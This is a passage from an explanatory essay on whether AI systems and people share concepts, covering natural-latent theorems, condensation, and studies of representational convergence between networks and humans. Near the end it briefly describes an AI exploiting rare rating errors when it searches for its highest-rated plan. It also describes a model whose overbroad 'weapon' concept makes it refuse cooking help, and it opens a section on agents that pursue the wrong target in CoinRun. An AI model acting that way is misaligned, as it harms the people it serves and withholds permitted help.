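3. The two results are also always equal. If R has a particular value with probability p, the chance that both results have that value is therefore p, but because they are independent, it is also p · p.
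4. So p = p · p, which means that p is 0 or 1. Once we know M, only one value of R is possible.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this also works approximately:

H(R given M) ≤ mediation error + 2 · (larger redundancy error).

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. It is then redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. A natural latent is therefore sufficient for the guarantee.

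It is also necessary, because Bob is allowed to use the raw observable X₁ as his latent. Once we know X₁, we learn nothing more about it from X₂, so X₁ counts as a mediator. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. Alice's latent must therefore be redundant, and it was already a mediator by assumption.

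If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in how they label the same information. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates this with a die rolled in two batches of 1,000. The die's bias is the smallest summary of one batch that keeps everything relevant to the other. It is also the largest piece of information we can calculate from either batch alone.

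### Coins, gases and trees

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Let R be whichever of heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty about R of 0.058 bits. The average is small because 1,000 flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. The second batch therefore leaves real doubt about R only if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half, which happens 6 per cent of the time. In those cases, the uncertainty is up to one bit.

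The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem says that someone who knows the bias will have at most

0 + 2 · 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

of uncertainty about R. We can halve this bound by counting the two redundancy errors separately, since one of them is zero.

R is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If the first batch contained 990 heads, we would expect close to 990 in the second, not merely more than 500. The bias does mediate, but it satisfies redundancy only approximately, since no finite batch reveals it exactly. If we round the bias coarsely, both batches will usually give the same rounded value, but they will still share some information that this value doesn't explain. Finer rounding explains more but makes the batches less likely to match on the last digit.

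Temperature is the standard physical example. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two small regions far apart each give a very precise estimate of the temperature, provided each contains a great many molecules. Once we know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and an alien physicist whose model explained why the two regions are correlated would have to represent it somehow.

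Wentworth also gives the example of a tree species' genome. A moderate sample of the trees is enough to work it out, and once we know it, examining one tree teaches us little more about another. Long before anyone discovered DNA, people could infer that trees of one species had something like this in common. A goal that referred to the species through this shared information could have survived the discovery of DNA, unlike AIXI-atomic's goal about carbon, which couldn't survive the discovery of nuclei.

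### Two lamps that usually match

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some fact about X₁ always equals some fact about X₂, and the observables are otherwise independent. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time, and match 90 per cent of the time. They share 0.53 bits of information, but all four combinations of on and off occur, so no fact about one lamp always equals a fact about the other, except a trivial one that never changes. Here are three possible latents:

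| Latent | Shared information it leaves unexplained | Uncertainty about it after seeing lamp 1 | Uncertainty about it after seeing lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 |
| The state of lamp 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| A hidden switch that each lamp obeys 94.7 per cent of the time | 0 | 0.30 bits | 0.30 bits |

Alice might explain the lamps by the hidden switch, while Bob uses the state of lamp 1. They make identical predictions, and both latents mediate, but Bob's leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Observing more evenings wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. A strong correlation isn't enough to force two observers to share a concept, and many everyday categories may be more like the lamps than like temperature.

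### Finding the translation

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find or compute it. The robot that stored a sum and a difference would satisfy the theorem, even though the designer's goal failed. If Bob's latent is a raw photograph, translating it into the cup's position means solving the whole problem of vision.

Chan and colleagues give an extreme case in which Bob stores the temperature after putting it through a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. His latent would contain exactly the same information as Alice's, so information theory treats the two as equivalent, but nobody could recover the temperature from his. When people say that shared concepts would make alignment easier, they mean concepts that we could recognise, which is a stronger condition than containing the same information. Wentworth accepted this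 criticism in 2023 and said that how minds encode abstractions had become his main subject, but the 2025 theorem still concerns only information.

### Dividing up the world

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Chan and colleagues object that different divisions can give different natural latents. In their example, a coin toss puts two particles both near +10 on a line or both near −10, and each particle's offset from that point is independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Which side they are on is almost exactly a natural latent, since you can tell the side from either particle and nothing else connects them.

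Physicists also describe the same particles by their midpoint and the distance from one to the other, counted as negative if they swap places. As with the object's size and brightness earlier, the sum and difference of the two errors are independent, so the midpoint and the separation share no information, and their only natural latent is a constant.

Wentworth replied that our universe has a strongly preferred way of dividing things up, because causes act locally. An animal's senses deliver information from one patch of its surroundings after another, not mixtures of five distant patches. A physicist who studies how everyday objects emerge from quantum mechanics commented that researchers there face the same choice of variables, and that several also rely on locality. One of Chan and colleagues wasn't persuaded, arguing that it seems perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their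 centre of mass and their positions relative to it, even though this combines information from every particle.

Wentworth's reply seems good enough for a robot and its owner in the same kitchen, since cameras and eyes both receive light from one direction at a time. It is weaker for a system that learns from text or financial data, where we have nothing as definite as space for deciding which pieces to compare.

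The agents must also make the same predictions, but real systems never do so exactly. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) addresses this problem by treating world-models as transducers, machines that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. It argues that a theory of convergence has to cover models with slightly different inputs and outputs, because developers train networks on slightly different data.

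### From a theorem to real minds

In 2023 Chan and colleagues found no theorem that implied any form of universality. They also criticised the existing results for describing infinite limits. According to the Telephone Theorem, for example, information passed along a chain of variables is either perfectly preserved or completely lost in the limit of an infinitely long chain. But most useful abstractions matter only at moderate distances. A gear's speed is relevant to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy.

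Wentworth agreed that finite cases were what mattered, and later admitted that they were harder than he expected. The theorem about Alice and Bob is an improvement because its error bounds apply to finite cases, such as two batches of coin flips or two nearby patches of metal.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect minds to often use natural latents where they exist, though the theorem does not show that all minds do. A system that can pass only a little information from one stage to the next will tend to keep the smallest adequate summary. A system that may lose some of its inputs will tend to track information it can still get from the rest. These are intuitive arguments about what training or evolution would favour, and they don't rule out a network that stores far more than it needs, as Bob did when he used a whole photograph.

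### Does an abstraction depend on the observer?

Any mind that wants to understand gases seems to need the concept of pressure. In a published conversation, a critic objected to Wentworth that pressure seems useless to somebody who cares only about the position of one particular molecule. Wentworth replied that such a person can't simply choose to track the molecule. Collisions magnify small errors so quickly that, without extremely precise measurements, nobody can predict its position far ahead any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. Those three quantities still summarise everything useful that ordinary observations can tell us about the gas's future.

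But an observer with precise enough instruments might need a different summary. Wentworth and the critic agreed that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can detect, and perhaps on what the observer wants to predict. In the theorem, too, a latent is natural only for a particular pair of observables.

The critic then asked whether an AI that developed a goal about tiny molecular patterns might also develop concepts that we couldn't understand. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game where players learn how to win only near the end, they benefit from collecting resources and information that would help with almost any objective. A mind that faces many such situations will learn a wide range of abstractions and can pick up others as needed. People can't see infrared light, for instance, but they can build thermal cameras. Wentworth therefore expects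 that we could understand an AI's molecular concepts once we focused on them. The critic found this reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, discusses many of the same points. Other readers complain that the hypothesis is hard to test. It concerns "most" cognitive systems, so its defenders can dismiss any pair of systems with different concepts as an exception. To make it testable, someone would have to specify which systems it covers and how much agreement it predicts.

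### Chairs, honesty and monogamy

Gases, coins and trees are convenient examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for returning to a few such cases and often being vague about how the mathematics applies to them. It proposes a more varied list, including balls in general and a particular ball, dogs in general and a particular dog, monogamy, and consciousness. Readers added other examples, some of them harder.

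One of these was the chair. Stools, rocking chairs and airline seats have little in common physically, so examining one tells us little about the shape of the next. We group them together because one person can sit on each of them, which depends on human bodies as much as on the furniture. An observer who never dealt with people might have no use for the category. Another reader mentioned studies in which dogs relied more than people on size and texture to sort objects, and less on shape.

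Honesty raises a more serious problem. A person who sets an ant trap makes ants carry poison home as if it were food, but we wouldn't normally call this dishonest. The reader who proposed the example suggested that honesty applies only between agents that communicate, and perhaps only between those of roughly equal ability. If so, a far more capable AI might have our concept of honesty but not apply it to its dealings with us.

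A second reader compared an ambush in war with a false surrender. Both deceive the enemy, but the false surrender also destroys a signal that both sides want to keep. A third reader thought the word "honesty" has approval built into it, just as "pest" has disapproval, so people who approve of an ambush won't call it dishonest. On that view, an observer who knew everything that was said and done might still need to know our values to apply the word as we do.

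The essay lists monogamy without analysing it. To treat it as a natural latent, someone would have to find two parts of the world that each reveal whether a couple is monogamous. Two separate months of the couple's behaviour may not be enough, because the word could refer to what they promised rather than what they do. One couple may have promised to be faithful while one partner is having an affair, and another may have agreed to see other people but never done so.

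Even simple concepts can be difficult. A reader of Chan and colleagues' critique gave the example of a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor. An observer can't tell from any one of these objects that there are three. A person's welfare is probably closer to honesty than to temperature, so the theorem helps least with some of the targets that matter most.

### Temperature, a mirror and goose pimples

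Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a weaker kind of natural latent. They kept mediation but replaced redundancy with the condition that once we know either observable, the other gives no further information about the latent. Such a latent is *stochastic*, because the observables may leave its exact value uncertain, while the kind in the theorem above is *deterministic*.

A reader illustrated the difference with a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that once you know the temperature, looking at the mirror doesn't help you predict whether you have goose pimples, and that once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin doesn't help you estimate the temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, although you can't determine it from either the mirror or your skin. The corresponding deterministic latent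 would be whether the room is above or below a certain temperature, provided that the mirror and your skin both change at about that temperature.

*$500 Bounty Problem* gives a similar example with a labelled coin that someone tosses in two batches of 200. The label states the coin's exact bias, which one can only estimate from the tosses. But either batch will usually show whether the bias is above or below a half, so this one bit of the label is approximately a deterministic latent.

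Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because finding three variables where each mediates between the other two is enough. But they guarantee much less about translation. Wentworth and Lorell say that using them led to an ugly caveat throughout an earlier paper, so they wanted to prove that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists.

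The attempt shows how unsettled the theory is. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof, but one step was wrong and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. By January 2026, researchers had found cases where the error from that step had no upper limit, according to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Based on numerical evidence, they still thought the conjecture was true. The original announcement now links to a new proof from August 2026. The failed proof didn't affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, which uses deterministic latents throughout.

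### Condensation

A natural latent bundles together everything that the observables redundantly share. For two patches of a gear, that includes the gear's speed and temperature. The theorem doesn't imply that speed and temperature are two concepts, or that either is a better concept than twice the speed plus three times the temperature. Chan and colleagues noted that none of the results explained why abstractions should come in separate pieces.

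Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, tries to identify the pieces. *Elementary Condensation* summarises the theory as claiming that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together to save space. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information so that we can answer a typical question by looking up a small part.

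Each latent in the theory has a list of the observables it helps to produce. In *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) score such a model on any set of observables by the sum of the information in each latent that contributes to at least one of them. This sum can't be less than the information in the observables themselves. If the two are equal for every set, the condensation is perfect.

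Suppose that three photographs show a kitchen table at the same moment, and the first two also show the cup. The table's position, the cup's position and the random grain of each photograph carry ten bits each. One model has a separate latent for each of these, and another stores all 50 bits in a single latent that produces every photograph:

| Photographs to reproduce | Information in them | Separate latents | Single latent |
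|---|---|---|---|
| The third | 20 bits | 20 bits | 50 bits |
| The first | 30 bits | 30 bits | 50 bits |
| The first and second | 40 bits | 40 bits | 50 bits |
| All three | 50 bits | 50 bits | 50 bits |

The model with separate latents is a perfect condensation. But there is no natural latent for all three photographs, because the table's position doesn't explain why the first two agree about the cup, and the cup's position isn't in the third. Condensation can handle this case because it allows a latent to concern only some of the photographs. Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent can serve as the shared part of a simple condensation, so the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

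For two perfect condensations, Eisenstat's theorem matches latents in groups rather than individually. Each group contains a latent and all those that contribute to the same observables and more. In the kitchen, the latent for the cup is matched together with the latent for the table. Another agent could store the table's position and the cup's distance to the right of the table's middle, which would also be a perfect condensation. A designer who mistook that distance for the cup's position along the wall would repeat the mistake made with the sum and difference.

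Condensation also can't separate the gear's speed from its temperature if every patch reveals both, because it merges latents that contribute to exactly the same observables.

Perfect condensations are rare, because a single observation has to reveal every latent that contributes to it. Gillen and Chiang illustrate this with 36 points in four clusters, with the clusters in two groups. A model with latents for the centre of each cluster and each group scores well but not perfectly, since one point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the whole set but badly on the last point alone, because reproducing that point requires the information from all the others.

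Eisenstat's theorem also covers imperfect cases, but *Research directions in condensation* (2026) acknowledges that the theory needs examples that are less artificial. One of the paper's examples is a collection of biased dice, where each observation might be the sum of rolls from two of them. If there are enough observations, and the dice contribute to sufficiently different sets of them, two good models should agree on the bias of each die.

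A picture of a tree is harder. One latent might describe the whole tree and others its branches. To match these latents between two models, current versions of the theory require that we can work out the tree's overall shape even when any one branch is hidden. We may not be able to do this if the hidden branch is large.

In other cases, the concepts may not match one to one. Suppose a point moves randomly left or right at each step, and two agents summarise its path by recording its position at certain moments. If they choose different moments, no variable in one summary corresponds to a single variable in the other, but a few variables from one will usually give a good estimate of any variable in the other. If cups were like this, the designer would have to find several variables in the robot's world-model and work out how to combine them.

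## Do separately trained networks, and people, form the same concepts?

The theorem about Alice and Bob gives conditions under which two observers must share a concept, but only measurement can show whether real networks and people do. If trained networks generally represent the world in the same way as each other and as people, the kitchen robot's designer could look for the cup in a new world-model by comparing that model with one that somebody already understands.

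### Who is near whom

A network turns each photograph or passage of text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers taken from its activations. To compare two networks, we can measure how close two items' embeddings are in one network and check whether the same items are also close in the other. We can't compare the embeddings number by number, because the seventh number in one network's list has no connection with the seventh in the other's, and the lists may have different lengths.

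The measure at the centre of the recent debate counts shared neighbours. Researchers give both networks the same items, list the k items nearest to each one in each network, and work out what share of the places on the lists match. Here is an example with five photographs and k = 2:

| Photograph | Two nearest in network A | Two nearest in network B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | spoon, bowl | bowl, cat | 1 |
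| Spoon | cup, bowl | bowl, cup | 2 |
| Bowl | spoon, cup | cup, spoon | 2 |
| Cat | dog, bowl | dog, cup | 1 |
| Dog | cat, bowl | cat, cup | 1 |

Seven of the ten places match, so the score is 0.7. A network that arranged the photographs at random would still score 0.5 on average, because each list names two of the four other photographs. For n items and lists of k neighbours, the chance score is k/(n − 1). With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, it is just under 0.01.

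Even with a perfect score, the designer wouldn't know how to read the cup's position from a world-model. One version of the model might store the positions of the cup and the table, while another stores the sum and difference of those positions. Switching between them only flips and rescales the whole arrangement of scenes, so every scene keeps the same neighbours and the two versions score 1. A high score is still useful because it suggests that a fairly simple translation exists, which a few labelled scenes might be enough to identify.

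### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Here the shadows are pictures and sentences, and the hypothesis is that networks recover more and more of the world that casts them.

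"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision networks on photographs of places. Networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than networks that did badly. The paper then compared vision networks given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision network represented as similar. Vision networks that had also learned from captions matched the language models best, but the trend also held for networks trained only on pictures.

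The highest score was 0.16, well above chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a real difference between the networks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained networks to form similar representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many of the odd ones a large network could otherwise adopt.

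They also prove a result about an idealised world, which consists of a series of events that a camera or a writer records. A network learns to tell whether two records, a and b, come from about the same time. If it does this as well as possible, then the similarity it gives them is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a given b nearby) / P(a)].

Suppose saucers make up 5 per cent of all records, but 40 per cent of those made around the same time as a cup. The similarity between saucer and cup is log₂(0.40/0.05) = 3. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the same percentages hold for pictures and descriptions, so a vision network and a language network will both learn a similarity of 3.

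Colour provides some evidence that this happens outside the idealised world. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and compared the results with the similarities that language models had learned from text. Both roughly matched the similarities that people perceive.

But real records don't correspond to events one to one. When the cereal box hides the cup, the camera records the same image whether or not the cup is there. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases, the amount of information two networks' inputs share limits how closely the networks can agree. In line with this, they found that language and vision networks agreed more when captions were longer and more detailed.

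### Correcting for size and for chance

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two such reasons. First, some measures compare the similarities between all items, near and far, and these measures give even unrelated networks a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions in their embeddings. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper network gives them more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match will be higher even if every match is a coincidence.

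Their correction treats both problems in the same way:

1. Find the best score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and find the best score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and find a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1.

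If the real score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125. A real score below the threshold gets a corrected score of zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 pictures with captions, as in the original study. It reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure that counts shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. More capable networks therefore agree more about which items are neighbours, though not about how far apart those neighbours are, and there is little evidence that their arrangements as a whole are becoming more alike. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

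*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the overall measures cover the entire arrangement and depend on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the entire arrangement but ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the items using links with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links the two networks share.

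On the same 204 pairs, this score was always above chance and generally rose with network size. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length. When the penalty was set so that a 10 per cent disagreement cut a link's weight to about 39 per cent, the local measure kept 39 per cent of its original score and the new measure kept 35 per cent. Any such penalty is bound to lower the scores, but this one also weakened the tendency of larger networks to agree more. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related across the whole arrangement, but much less on the distances between them.

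Their new measure and the old one partly count the same links, because the shortest set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour. This overlap probably contributes to the very high correlation between the two measures, 0.968.

### Cars in the same pose

Both re-analyses kept the original set of 1,024 pictures, and its small size matters a great deal. The nearest picture to a red sports car may be some other vehicle only because the set contains nothing closer. Two networks can then have the same nearest picture without having much else in common.

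Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. As a collection grows, a vision network and a language model may find different but sensible neighbours. The vision network might find a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model a caption about the same model of car. With ten neighbours, agreement between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million, and with a single neighbour it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Agreement between two networks that both worked with images, or both with text, stayed stable.

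Agreement between pictures and text also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks divide the world into the same coarse kinds of thing, but organise the members of each kind differently. On their reading, the "local" agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues is also coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%. The same is true of the links that You and colleagues counted. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards greater agreement flattens with more recent language models.

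The well-supported part of the hypothesis is that networks tend to form the same broad categories. The kitchen robot and a language model would probably both group cups with bowls and separate them from cats. That helps a designer find the region of a world-model that represents crockery, but it won't pick out the cup the owner inherited from their grandmother.

### Translation without a dictionary

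Two text networks have more in common than a vision network and a language model do. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between the embeddings of different text models without any examples of the same passage embedded by both. This is like learning to translate between two languages using two libraries that have no books in common, without a dictionary.

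Their system, vec2vec, has an input and an output network for each text model, with a shared network in the middle. It trains on about a million embeddings from each model, made from different passages, and has to meet several requirements together:

- Another network, trained to spot fakes, shouldn't be able to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that goes into the shared network and back out to its own model should come back almost unchanged.
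- So should an embedding that the system translates into the other model's form and back again.
- Passages should keep their similarities to one another after translation.

With only the first requirement, the system could turn a passage about cups into a convincing embedding of a passage about tax. The last requirement makes this difficult, because whatever the system turned "saucers" into would have to relate to tax as saucers relate to cups.

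Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same passage. Across 20 combinations of five models, it did between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. Six of those combinations are weak evidence, because their embeddings matched at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, so the system had found a real correspondence. The theorem about natural latents guarantees only that a translation exists, whereas Jha and colleagues found one.

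The system had trained on passages from Wikipedia, and it did less well on other kinds of text. These are the shares of correct matches for three of the combinations:

| Translation | Wikipedia passages | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to GTE | 93% | 96% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The last row shows that high average similarity does not guarantee that the right record can be identified. On medical records, the translated embeddings had an average similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. That is almost the same as the 0.83 for Wikipedia passages. Yet the closest record was the right one only 1 per cent of the time, and on average about 1,400 records were closer than the right one. Presumably, medical records are so alike that a translated embedding can be close to the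 correct one and still be closer to another patient's.

Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Their version of the hypothesis covers only networks with the same kind of input and the same training objective. An engineer translating a robot's world-model into a familiar one could not count on the two models sharing either.

### The odd one out

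Agreement between networks would be little help to a designer if people organised the world differently. Psychologists test how people group things by showing someone three pictures and asking which one doesn't belong. The choice shows which two the person considers most alike. We can run the same test on a network by pairing the two pictures with the closest embeddings and treating the third as the odd one out.

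*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind gave the odd-one-out test to people and vision networks. Shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both reliably picked the cake. Shown lemons, a red telephone box and a gazelle, people disagreed among themselves. In the most revealing cases, people agreed with one another but not with the networks. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most of the networks chose the cat, apparently because the networks gave more weight to background colour and texture. The researchers found similar errors in many types of vision network, including some trained with labels and some trained without them.

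They then trained networks to answer more as people do. Psychologists had already collected millions of human choices, but these covered only a few thousand pictures. When a large network trains on so few, it memorises them and loses some of its earlier abilities. The researchers therefore proceeded in three steps:

1. They froze a capable vision network and trained a small extra component on the human choices.
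2. They used this combined system as a stand-in for people, and had it make millions of odd-one-out choices about a million new pictures.
3. They trained other networks on those choices.

Before this training, one network's embeddings mixed animals, food and furniture together, and afterwards they formed separate groups. The training moved the embeddings of two dogs closer together and those of an owl and a lorry further apart. The retrained networks' choices matched people's substantially more often, including on a new set of questions. Their choices were also less certain where people took longest to decide.

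Ordinary training, then, doesn't reliably teach a vision network which things people think belong together. But the first step worked with only a small component added to a frozen network, so most of the information behind people's choices must already have been in the network, with too little weight. This is better for the designer than a missing concept would be, although correcting it took millions of human judgements.

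The retrained networks were also better at learning a new category from one picture and at handling unfamiliar types of image. Lampinen and Greff see this as a sign that human-like organisation improves vision. It could also be evidence for natural abstractions, if the human arrangement describes the world better. But people chose the categories used in the tests, so a network that groups things as people do would have an advantage whether or not the groups are natural.

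### Is an olive a vehicle?

A language model that agrees a car is a vehicle may only be repeating what it has read thousands of times. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) therefore asked questions that hardly anyone would write down, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. They used lists of objects from a study by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, and asked AI systems and people whether each object belonged to its own category and to each of the others.

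Some models accepted "words" as vehicles and as clothing. They also counted several vegetables as fruit and classed very different kinds of things as weapons. Some of these disagreements with people aren't clear mistakes, since a botanist calls a tomato a fruit and almost any heavy object can serve as a weapon. But the boundaries of a system's concepts affect what it does. If an AI is told never to help anybody obtain a weapon, and its concept of a weapon includes many kitchen utensils, it will refuse to help people cook. The researchers report that such differences do lead to problematic behaviour in use.

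Other comparisons have also found that models and people agree broadly but differ in detail. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) used older data from Rosch, in which people rated how typical each member of a category was, with a robin, for example, rated a very typical bird. Language models divided things into roughly the same categories as people, but captured these differences in typicality poorly.

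*The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 language models name a member of a category, such as a fruit. When each model got one vote, 92 per cent of the votes went to answers that some person had also given. But the models' favourite answer matched people's in only five of the 14 categories with full human data. The models also agreed with one another much more than people did. Their favourite answer took 75 per cent of the votes on average, compared with 34 per cent for people's. Orange was the first fruit that came to mind for 14 per cent of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 answers from the models.

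Agreement is weaker still for abstract concepts. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared the colours that people and vision-language models associate with words. For bananas, pumpkins and pigs, the best models matched people closely, and even reproduced people's tendency to remember things as more vividly coloured than they are. For words like "danger" and "hope", the models' choices differed systematically from the colours people agreed on. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), three leading models described concepts more through word associations than people did, and much less through feelings and inner states. The three models came from different companies but resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

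This is a problem for anyone who wants to aim an AI at a person's welfare, because feelings and inner states are a large part of welfare. Rane, Ho and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what people value, and even what they are able to value, depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. If they are right, an AI that tries to learn our values without our concepts will misinterpret the evidence.

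### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

A machine can also have a useful concept that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in it that might be new to people by searching its activations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They then discarded any pattern that another network couldn't learn from examples or that human games already accounted for.

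Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have made and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

This supports the idea that people can pick up an unfamiliar natural abstraction from examples. But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also excluded concepts that were hard to teach, so the result doesn't show that people could learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move may also have reached it through a different idea. This hardly matters in chess, where the move is what counts, but it would matter if people had to predict how a machine would apply the concept in a situation new to both.

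### From similar maps to the same cup

Even if two networks arranged everything identically, the cause might be the human influence they share rather than the way the world is. People wrote the captions and web pages, and they chose what to photograph. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The three models in *The Grounding Gap* fit this explanation well. If the world alone had determined their concepts, they should have moved towards people's concepts as well as towards one another's. AlphaZero is a better test because it had no human games to copy, though the rules of the game it learned were human.

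A philosophical objection applies even if the data are independent. If something in a network responds to both cups and good photographs of cups, it could represent cups and be mistaken about the photographs, or it could correctly represent anything that is either a cup or a photograph of one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures based on how representations vary together cannot solve it. Two vision networks that have only ever processed photographs could agree perfectly on every image, and we would still not know whether either had a concept of a physical cup. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation to carry out a task. For example, if a robot reaches for a cup's handle and corrects itself when its fingers meet paper, that is evidence that it represents cups and treated the photograph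 as one by mistake. Comparing embeddings could not provide this evidence.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data line up, but argues that a Platonic explanation is unnecessary. In the idealised argument by Huh and colleagues, the underlying reality is a series of events. The 2026 paper argues that representations can't converge to events, because events aren't representations. Huh and colleagues could reasonably answer that networks converge on a model of how often events occur together. But this makes their claim more modest, because many different things in the world could produce the same frequencies.

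The most serious difficulty for a designer is that all these scores are averages over ordinary examples, while an AI with a goal looks for the actions it rates highest. Suppose an AI rates a million possible plans out of 100 for how well they would serve someone's welfare. On 999,000 of them, its rating matches the one the person would give after careful thought, and none gets more than 90. It makes errors on the other 1,000, and its highest rating, 97, goes to a plan that deserves 20. The AI's concept of welfare is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but if it searches all the plans for the highest rating, it will choose the one that deserves 20.

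This is Goodhart's law again, and none of the similarity scores reported here can rule it out. They come from pictures and texts that people had already collected, whereas the AI in this example picked out its plan because the plan scored unusually high. The questions about olives and vehicles are closer to a suitable test, because they cover cases where nobody would normally check for disagreement.

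The designer could have a second network score the plan too, and reject the plan if the two scores differ. That would catch the error only if the second network didn't make the same one. Language models from different companies resemble one another more than they resemble people, so they may well be wrong about the same plans. People would be more independent reviewers, but like the owner of the vault, they may be unable to understand the plan.

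## CoinRun and test-gaming agents: what training aims at

A designer who had found the representation of the cup in a robot's world-model would still need to make the robot pursue the cup itself. To study what trained agents pursue, researchers have rewarded an agent for reaching one thing, then tested it with that thing separated from whatever accompanied it during training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

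The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which an agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent dies if it hits an obstacle and gets a reward only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

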